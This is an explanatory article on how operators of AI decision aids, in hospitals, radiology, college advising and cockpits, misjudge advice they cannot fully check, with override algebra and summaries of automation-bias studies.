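# Operator error when AI decision aids use more data than people can understand

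## What is the information gap between an AI decision aid and its operator?

An AI decision aid is a program that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person, the operator, makes the final decision. Hospitals use decision aids to flag patients at risk, banks to score loan applicants, and fraud teams to find suspicious payments. The information gap is the difference between what the aid uses to reach its advice and what the operator can see, process and follow. This gap can lead an operator to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Even an operator who rightly accepts the advice may carry it out badly because they don't understand what it is based on.

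In a hypothetical hospital ward, a program estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses about 200 variables from the past 48 hours, such as pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses. It shows a nurse a patient's name, a risk of 81% and a recommendation to begin sepsis treatment. If each variable was recorded once an hour, the estimate rests on 9,600 readings, and the nurse, who has two minutes, would have to take in 80 a second to go through them once. A figure of 200 variables is realistic, at least for intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit*, citing an essay by Alan Morris, says doctors must contend with 236 variables for a patient on a ventilator.

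### Three forms of the gap

In the simplest case, the operator lacks access to the data. The nurse's screen shows only the 81%, perhaps because the laboratory results sit in another system or because the supplier does not disclose what the program uses. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection authority CNIL, describes a similar situation as the usual one, in which systems produce quick estimates that people must use to make decisions but provide nothing objective for assessing those estimates. A loan officer who receives a credit score without the record behind it is in the same position.

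If the nurse can instead open every chart, the obstacle is volume. The nurse has to read all the values and also consider how they affect one another. Low blood pressure in a patient who has just had a sedative means something different from low blood pressure in a patient with a rising temperature. Statisticians call this an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Two hundred variables form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples.

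*Decision Support Systems in Oncology* describes an experiment that tested how well people can follow such dependencies. Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions in problems that were hard to break into smaller parts. Accuracy and speed fell steeply between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. The article's conclusion that five variables are the limit of human capacity for a decision seems too strong for a hospital ward, because the participants had to hold every variable in mind at once, whereas an experienced nurse combines a dozen readings into one impression ("he is going into shock"). The article also acknowledges that machines cannot easily copy this kind of intuition. Still, the experiment explains why giving operators access to the charts does not close the information gap. According to *Variable Importance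 and Prediction Methods for Longitudinal Problems with Missing Variables*, clinicians in practice base decisions on rules of thumb and the few variables they can keep in their heads, though the article offers this as background rather than as a finding.

Even with a shorter chart, the nurse would not know how the program reasons. If the program used only ten variables, all familiar and all on the screen, the nurse would see a normal temperature, a slightly fast pulse, a few blood results and the figure of 81%, but could not tell which readings raised the figure or whether the program gave weight to something that any nurse would dismiss. Airline pilots had a similar problem with the flight management system, the computer that handles much of an airliner's navigation. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, Sarter and Woods found that pilots who had been trained on the system, and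 could work it in standard situations, were still surprised when it changed its mode of operation without a command from them, either because the aircraft had reached a target state or as a protective measure.

One alert can involve all of these difficulties, and fixing one may expose another. For example, if a hospital gives the nurse access to the full record, the nurse then has too much data to review.

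### Facts that only the operator has

The gap also runs the other way. The nurse may know that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, which accounts for the pulse; that the blood-pressure cuff kept slipping; that the patient's daughter finds him more confused than yesterday. None of this is in the record. Facts of this sort, relevant to the case, available to the operator and missing from the system, are private information. They are a large part of the reason for keeping a person in the decision, since an operator who could only reread the system's own inputs, more slowly, would have little to add. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, extend their model of an operator with limited attention in just this way, with one set of features for the machine and another for the human. (A feature is one item of input data, such as a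 blood pressure reading.)

To use private information well, the operator also needs to know which facts the system has left out, and often cannot find out. Suppose the nurse knows that the patient had surgery yesterday. If the surgery is among the 200 variables, the 81% already reflects it, and a nurse who raises the estimate because of it counts the same fact twice. If the surgery is not among them, and the nurse assumes that the program has included it, it is not counted at all. Even a nurse who knows everything about the patient can make either mistake without knowing which variables the program uses.

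Operators who don't know which data the aid used also have trouble checking its alerts. A nurse who sees a pulse of 118 on the monitor may take it as confirmation of an alert. But the aid may have used that same pulse to produce the alert. If so, checking the monitor can usefully confirm that the input was correct, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that the alert is right.

### Right and wrong reliance

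Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes all three from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. An operator can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

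This definition of over-reliance describes a result, whether or not the operator was careful. A nurse who starts treatment because of a false alert has over-relied, even if nothing on the ward could have shown that the alert was false.

Researchers on automation also distinguish errors of commission, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, defines errors of commission more strictly: the person follows the directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Under this definition, a nurse with no access to the data cannot commit the error, because the nurse has nothing to check the advice against.

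A nurse who treats a patient because of a false alert is over-relying on the decision aid, and so is a nurse who walks past a deteriorating patient because no alert has come. An alert at least gives the nurse something to question, but without one, a nurse with thirty patients has no particular reason to open that patient's chart.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Hospitals and researchers can easily count how often operators follow the system's recommendations, but a high count does not necessarily show good judgement. In a hypothetical example, a system gives each of three nurses 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 of which are right.

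| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Nurse B | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
| Nurse C | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 80% |

Nurses B and C agree with the system equally often, even though B makes no mistakes, while C accepts all of the system's errors and rejects ten correct recommendations. Nurse A agrees most often, but may have done so without looking at any charts. The share of correct decisions is a better measure, but A's 90% is just the system's accuracy, so it doesn't measure A's judgement either.

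Agreement can also be a coincidence. A nurse who decides to treat before seeing the alert agrees with it, but the alert did not affect the decision. To check whether advice influenced a decision, most experimenters ask for a decision, show the advice, and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis count 20 of their 22 studies as using this design. It allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they started wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they started right and the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the advice agreed from the start, since those cases cannot show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

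These measures work better in the laboratory than on a hospital ward because they compare an operator's answers before and after seeing the aid's advice. A nurse who learns of a problem from the alert has no earlier answer to compare. The participants in 20 of the 22 studies were also novices rather than professionals.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplied to banks. A bank employee formally made each lending decision. According to Barot, the employees systematically followed the score, and the Court treated this complete agreement as evidence that they were not reviewing it. The Court concluded that their intervention was not meaningful and that the score amounted to a fully automated decision.

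### Judgement and execution

An operator who accepts an AI aid's advice then has to act on it. A nurse who correctly accepts an alert has to take blood cultures, get a doctor to order antibiotics, start fluids and measure again. If the nurse takes the cultures after the first dose of antibiotic instead of before it, or lets an hour pass between two steps that belong together, the patient may lose the benefit of the advice. This is an error of execution, a mistake in carrying out accepted advice, as distinct from an error of judgement, a mistake in deciding whether to accept it. The information gap can contribute to both. A nurse who does not know which readings set off the alert does not know which ones to watch afterwards for signs that the treatment is working.

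Records often don't show whether an operator doubted a recommendation or believed it but couldn't act on it right away. If an alert appeared at six and the patient received antibiotics at nine, the nurse may have doubted the alert for three hours, or may have believed it at once and waited for the pharmacy. Both cases look the same in an adherence rate, which is how often an operator does what the system recommends, but better evidence about the alert would help only the nurse who doubted it.

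### From control rooms to cockpits

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem, mainly in industrial plants. A plant installs automatic control because the computer does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether the computer is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer will make them faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear by what standard the operator should judge.

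She also saw a gap in reasoning. An operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement begins unless it works by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Time also matters. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, much longer than the nurse's two minutes. On execution, she remarked only briefly, and without citing an experiment, that an operator who follows advice will react more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who can work out the sequence of actions alone.

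Her argument is strongest when the operator has only the information the computer has. A nurse who saw the cuff slip can doubt an alert without redoing the calculation. Her paper is still a starting point for the field, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses her definition of an irony, a solution that expands the problem, to criticise human factors as a discipline.

In the 1990s, psychologists studied the question in simulated cockpits. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses its title as the name for the errors of omission and commission people make when they rely on automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Skitka's NASA report describes the cleanest comparison. Eighty students, who were not taking part as pilots, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and responded to 100 events. Half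 had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. (The report's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but the average implies 59%.) On six other occasions, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and the students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times. They believed the aid was fallible, estimating on average that about 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still gave more correct responses than those without it (88.67 compared with 83.68).

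A follow-up with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each directive reduced errors. An explicit warning about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but did not change errors of omission.

Professional pilots did no better in one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, and afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The magazine does not give the number of pilots.

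The information gap in these experiments was narrow. The students could see a handful of accurate gauges, and the pilots had five indicators that they knew how to read. They erred by skipping a check they could have done, often while busy with something else, whereas the nurse with 9,600 readings and two minutes could not have completed the check.

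## When does an operator's judgement improve on advice they cannot fully check?

An operator who can't redo a system's calculation can still improve on its advice by overriding it, or deciding differently, mostly when it is wrong. How selective the overrides must be depends on the system's accuracy, and for a yes/no decision this can be worked out with simple algebra.

Suppose a system is right in a share p of cases, and the operator overrides a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and overriding a right one always gives an error. The final decision is therefore right if the system is right and the operator leaves it alone, or if the system is wrong and the operator steps in:

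joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)s

Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)s − pf, which is the errors caught minus the right answers spoiled. This is positive only if

s/f > p/(1 − p)

The left-hand side measures the operator's discernment, which is how many times more likely they are to override a wrong answer than a right one. The right-hand side is the odds that the system is right.

If the sepsis program is right 90% of the time, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones 9 to 1, so the nurse improves on it only if she is more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. A nurse who overrides 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones has a ratio of only 6, and joint accuracy is 87%, lower than the 90% she would get by accepting every answer. If she overrides only 5% of the right answers, the ratio is 12 and joint accuracy rises to 91.5%.

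| System accuracy | Ratio s/f must exceed | Errors caught per 1,000 cases if s = 0.6 | Right answers the operator can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 180 of 300 | fewer than 180 of 700 |
| 80% | 4 | 120 of 200 | fewer than 120 of 800 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 of 100 | fewer than 60 of 900 |
| 99% | 99 | 6 of 10 | fewer than 6 of 990 |

An operator therefore has to be more discerning to improve on a better system. The nurse who raised a 90% program to 91.5% would, with the same habits, lower a 99% program to about 94.7%. An operator who can't tell right advice from wrong has a ratio of 1, so their overrides help only if the system is wrong more than half the time. If they override a random tenth of a 90% program's answers, accuracy falls to 82%.

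Put more simply, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. A hospital that learns how its patients fared could check this from its records. The threshold stays at one half as the system improves, but it becomes harder to meet because there are fewer wrong answers to find. Many judges fall short when they override algorithmic recommendations, according to work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that Guo and Spiess cite.

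The formula gives every error the same weight, which is wrong for sepsis. Suppose 90% of the program's "no sepsis" results are correct, and a missed infection does three times as much harm as an unnecessary course of treatment. After such a result, the nurse needs a ratio above 3 instead of 9 to do more good than harm by treating anyway.

### What private information adds

Information that only the operator has can help them tell when the program is wrong. Suppose the blood-pressure cuff slipped in 30% of the cases that the program gets wrong and in 2% of those it gets right. A nurse who overrides the program whenever, and only when, the cuff slipped is 15 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. The nurse can do this without checking any of the 9,600 readings.

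With a program that is 99% accurate, the same rule would lower accuracy to 97.3%. That figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the cuff has slipped in the same share of both programs' errors. A program that already makes the most of its data will err mainly where the data are misleading, so a slipped cuff might account for a larger share of its errors.

A fact is only worth adding if the advice doesn't already reflect it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In the model, how much the recommendation adds to what the person already knows is one of the two main factors that determine whether it helps. Correlation neglect, a term in the paper's subtitle, is the common mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

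This mistake can be large. Suppose one patient in ten has cancer, and a certain shadow is six times as common on scans with cancer as on scans without. Seeing the shadow raises the probability of cancer from 10% to 40%. If an AI system then flags the scan because of the same shadow, the probability is still 40%, but a radiologist who counts the flag as a second, equally strong sign will estimate it at 80%.

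Real radiologists seem to make both this mistake and an opposite one. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. They found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

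### Averaging and correcting

An operator can also misuse private information by averaging their own numerical estimate with the system's. Suppose a system values a house at 300,000 without data on damage that lowers the value by 80,000. The operator has seen the damage and would have estimated 240,000 before looking at the advice. Averaging gives 270,000, whereas subtracting the damage from the system's estimate gives 220,000.

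If the system is right about everything except the damage, the house is worth 220. No weighted average of the operator's 240 and the system's 300 can reach that value, because every such average lies between the two. The operator valued the undamaged house at 320 and subtracted 80 for the damage. A simple average of the two estimates gives 270, which is equivalent to valuing the undamaged house at 310, close to the correct 300, but subtracting only 40 for the damage.

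The same habit makes the estimate worse when the house is undamaged. An operator who would have valued the house at 260, and who knows nothing that the system doesn't, turns a good estimate of 300 into 280. People who give the advice a constant weight therefore follow it too closely when they know something important that the system doesn't, and not closely enough otherwise.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes naive advice weighting, in which people give an algorithm's advice a constant weight. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which data the algorithm used (feature transparency) reduced error by 25%,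 even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the advice, which reduced error by 34%.

The result for feature transparency matters most for the information gap, because it suggests that operators can make better use of advice even if they can't follow the calculation. The valuer, for example, only needs to know whether the system has seen the damage to avoid counting it twice. But predicting demand for products is much less complicated than treating a patient, and a list of 200 variables may be too long for a nurse to use.

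*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a reason to ask people for a correction instead of a full estimate. People are inconsistent, and in a full estimate this affects how they judge the floor area, the location and everything else the algorithm has already handled, while in a correction it affects only how they judge the damage. The paper proves that the advantage of asking for corrections grows with people's random error in using the algorithm's data, shrinks with their random error in using private information, and disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

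### Private information in college advising

Showing that professionals use private information well is harder, because records seldom include what they knew. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually full records from a randomised trial at Georgia State University. An early-warning program rated students' academic risk. Advisers who could see the ratings met the students and chose from 20 interventions, such as correcting a course schedule or suggesting career counselling. The trial assigned 520 students to this scheme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the scheme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and six more credits on average. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

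These gains could have come from any part of the scheme. The advisers had special training and about 150 students each, compared with 300 per adviser elsewhere at the university. None of the ten other institutions in the trial saw significant benefits.

To look for the advisers' own contribution, Schechtman and colleagues paired students with nearly identical administrative records, such as school grades and test scores, and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs. If the advisers' actions had no effect and reflected nothing beyond those records, swapping would not change how well the actions predicted the students' later results. Swapping did change this for five of the 20 types of intervention. Those five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, so they estimate that 67% of interventions were potentially "expertly targeted", meaning that the adviser chose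 them because of information the algorithm did not have, and that they helped because of that choice.

The word "potentially" matters because Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot establish expertise by themselves. An action may predict a result for reasons other than expertise. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably intends to come back whatever the adviser recommends. Recommending a schedule is one of the five interventions, and advisers did it for most students by default, so counting every instance towards the 67% seems generous. On the other hand, the test has little power to detect expertise in rare interventions.

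Three of the five interventions predicted worse grades. The advisers may have done harm, or they may have picked out students already in trouble for reasons the records did not show. Their notes support the second explanation. Advisers most often told students to book an appointment because the students had missed one or never made one, and one such student had no permanent home.

The notes also give examples of private information. One adviser learned that a student's health condition made walking difficult, and arranged classes close together. Another let a student drop a mathematics course and retake it in the summer, after the student explained that it needed special attention. When a different student merely wanted a break from mathematics, a third adviser pressed them to take the course. The reasons varied too much for a few more database fields to capture.

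The researchers did not have the program's past risk ratings, so the study can't give values for s and f. Advisers also had a different job from the nurse who accepts or rejects an alert. The program estimated which students were at risk, and the advisers decided how to respond. An operator's private information can be valuable for deciding how to respond even if the operator never overrides the system's risk estimate.

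### When the pair can beat both

A person and an algorithm achieve complementarity when their combined result is better than either achieves alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) worked out when this is possible. They divide cases into types, called regimes, and give the person and the algorithm an average error, or loss, on each. The person puts a weight between 0 and 1 on their own judgement and the rest on the algorithm's.

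In the paper's example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Half of the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2.

| Scenario | Patient type | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Loss together | Average together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
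| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 | |

In the first scenario, doctors rely on themselves for the patients they judge badly and on the algorithm for those it judges badly, and the pair does worse than either alone. In the second, doctors mostly rely on whichever is better, and the pair does better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In the third, doctors weigh their own judgement and the algorithm's as they did in the second, but the two differ more in which patients they judge well, so the pair does better than either alone.

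Donahue and colleagues prove a general condition. If H is the doctor's average loss, A is the algorithm's smaller average loss, h and a are their losses on a given type of patient, and w is the weight on the doctor, complementarity requires that

(H − A) × average w < Cov(w, a − h)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The left-hand side is the loss from listening to someone who is worse on average, and is 0.125 in all three scenarios. The right-hand side is the gain from listening at the right times. It is −0.16 in the first scenario, 0.10 in the second and 0.175 in the third, so the gain exceeds the loss only in the third. The override formula has the same structure, where the loss is the right answers spoiled and the gain is the errors caught.

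Complementarity is impossible if neither the doctor's loss nor the algorithm's varies across types of patient, if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the doctor uses a constant weight. It can be possible even when both do worse on the same type. In one example, both do worse on type 1, where the doctor's loss is 1.48 and the algorithm's is 0.53. The pair still reaches a loss of 0.45 because the doctor is almost perfect on type 2.

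In simulations without human participants, *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) found that as the person and machine shared more input features, more of the gain from combining their judgements came from relying on the person in some cases and the machine in others, and less came from blending their answers within a case.

The impossibility results depend on Donahue and colleagues' assumption that, on each type of case, the pair's loss lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The valuation example violates this assumption. The valuer's own estimate of 240 was off by 20 and the system's 300 by 80, but the corrected figure of 220 was exactly right. Even simple averaging can beat both estimates if their errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. The rule against constant weights is therefore much less secure for numerical estimates than for yes/no decisions,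 where there is no middle answer to choose. Donahue and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

Under the same assumptions, a pair that achieves complementarity must leave at least one type of patient worse off than the unaided doctor would. In the third scenario, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 while the average loss falls. If the types correspond to groups such as the old and the young, a hospital may reasonably prefer a smaller average gain spread more evenly.

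### How often pairs succeed

In experiments so far, complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, has been uncommon. Guo and Spiess report that *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, draws on this analysis and on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable decision aids. It describes the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake-review detection, in which help from an AI more accurate than the person improves the person's decisions, but the pair often performs worse than the AI alone. The article attributes the shortfall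 partly to psychology, including people's need to feel that they have contributed.

The override formula suggests that pairs would often fall short even without such motives. In one study that the article cites, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time when they diagnosed a lung cancer from CT scans, and an AI system was right 80% of the time. If this is treated as a yes/no decision and the radiologists' errors are unrelated to the system's, a radiologist who always goes with their own reading will override 60% of the system's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. The ratio of these two rates is 1.5, but it must be more than 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time. To exceed 4, the radiologist would have to know when to trust their own reading over the system's, and the article acknowledges that current systems rarely give people any indication of this.

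The average over 106 studies doesn't show what happens when operators have information the program lacks, as a nurse or a college adviser may. Expecting an operator and a program together to outperform the better of the two alone is also a demanding standard. It is the right standard for a bank that could let its program decide without an employee. A hospital that must keep a nurse in the decision has more reason to compare the nurse's decisions with and without the program. By that standard, adding the program can be an improvement even if the nurse using it does worse than the program would alone.

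## How often do operators follow wrong advice?

An operator's contribution to a system depends partly on s, the share of the system's wrong answers that the operator overrides. Researchers estimate s by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they still reach the right answer. The results vary widely. Despite wrong advice, senior radiology residents in one experiment chose the right next step for a patient about nine times in ten, while inexperienced radiologists in another rated an image correctly only one time in five.

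The lower figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category:

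| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check each suggestion by reading the mammogram as they normally would. They would probably have made some of the errors without the suggestions, but every image came with one, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone.

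Some of the errors people make with wrong advice would probably have happened without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without an AI's markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers were wrongly suspicious of these scans in 11 of 30 readings (37%) without the AI and in 23 of 30 (77%) with it, so the AI accounts for only 40 of the 77 percentage points. Moderately experienced readers went from 12 of 30 to 16, and very experienced readers stayed at 11.

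A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors.

Well before current AI systems, researchers knew that people sometimes follow wrong computer advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule 33% to 48% of wrong advice. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms much less accurately with wrong computer advice than with no advice.

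### The effect of experience

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right in half of the readings and deliberately wrong in the other half. The residents then chose a next step, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening.

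Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 58 of 75 readings (77.3%) when the estimate was right and 34 of 75 (45.3%) when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy was 92% when the estimate was right and 48% when it understated the risk. Fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 68 of 75 readings when the estimate was right and 67 when it was wrong.

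The senior residents seem to have recognised the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's figure was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. The errors were large, at 33 to 80 percentage points, and the senior residents might have missed smaller ones. Like the mammography experiment, this one had no group working without AI.

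A preprint on autism suggests the same thing, but the study is far too small to give a rate. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to read four real cases each and decide whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. About half of the clinicians had completed their medical training. In two of the four cases, a decision aid underlined sentences that matched the official diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. The clinicians could read the full case notes in all four cases.

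The aid's suggestion was wrong in ten of the 84 decisions. Trainees made four of these and got all of them wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of their six right. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, but one correct decision by a trainee would have raised the trainees' accuracy from 0% to 25%. Across all decisions, clinicians were right 24 times out of 42 with the aid and 28 times out of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

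In one case in this study, the researchers accidentally left a sentence in a child's notes stating that the child had autism, while the aid suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who had the aid decided correctly, compared with three of the six who didn't have it. Half of the unaided clinicians therefore missed or disregarded a plain statement of the answer, which shows that people with access to a record may not use what is in it, even without wrong advice from an AI system.

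### A heart-sound aid that stopped working

An aid that used to work well may also stop working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, examined this situation. According to *A human in the loop is not a control*, an essay on corporate oversight of AI (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

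The physicians overrode the system more often than not, although Neely is right to conclude that they did not do so reliably. When a system is always wrong, a user can only be right by overriding it. So if the physicians were right in about 58% of cases in the last block, they overrode the system in at least that share of cases and followed it in at most about 42%. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right only 45.5% of the time when the advice was wrong, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

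The physicians also did worse than the system while it still worked. In the first block, the system was right 90% of the time and the physicians about 81%, so they replaced more right answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with right ones. Neely gives no figure for physicians working without the system, so it's unclear whether the system raised their accuracy in the first block, or how far its errors in the last block lowered it below their normal level.

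Neely reports that only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. A physician can override an answer without concluding that the system is faulty, because a single disagreement may look like a hard case. A hospital that relies on its staff to report a failing aid could therefore take a long time to learn of the problem. According to Neely, the trial's authors favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns over thousands of decisions.

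The physicians could partly check the advice by listening to the heart sounds. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. An attentive physician could notice the contradiction, but may not have known which cue to believe. The fall in accuracy to 58% may therefore be due partly to confusing evidence, not just wrong advice.

One group had to form a view before seeing the system's answer, a type of cognitive forcing. Neely reports that this did not improve performance, and that in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the answer first. If the 48 physicians were split evenly, each group had only 24, and Neely gives no margin of error, so the result is better evidence that forcing did not help much than that it did harm.

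The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the system failed more abruptly than most systems would in practice. Neely notes these limits and adds that the paper describes its results as initial evidence.

In a similar experiment, Peters and Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse during the task. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to a summary by TRR 318, their research centre at Paderborn University.

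### Doctors who could see how patients fared

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors discover that a system is faulty by watching what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, the first with 105 people who reported being doctors and the second with 118. For each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, participants chose whether to give an experimental drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

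An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Share treated, "high sensitivity" | Share treated, "low sensitivity" | Rated effectiveness, "high" | Rated effectiveness, "low" | Correct rating |
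|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors could have discovered that the labels were wrong, but this was hard because they had to keep track of recoveries among treated and untreated patients of both types. Their own choices also limited the evidence. In the first experiment they treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients, so on average they saw how only about three out of 30 fared without the drug. A nurse who treats every patient with a sepsis alert has the same problem, because she never finds out which of them would have been fine without treatment.

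Some of the error in the second experiment has little to do with AI. People often overrate a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels to show how large this effect was. The gap of about 20 points between the two types of patient is better evidence of the labels' effect, since the two types differed only in their labels. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among internet users, using labels it did not attribute to an AI.

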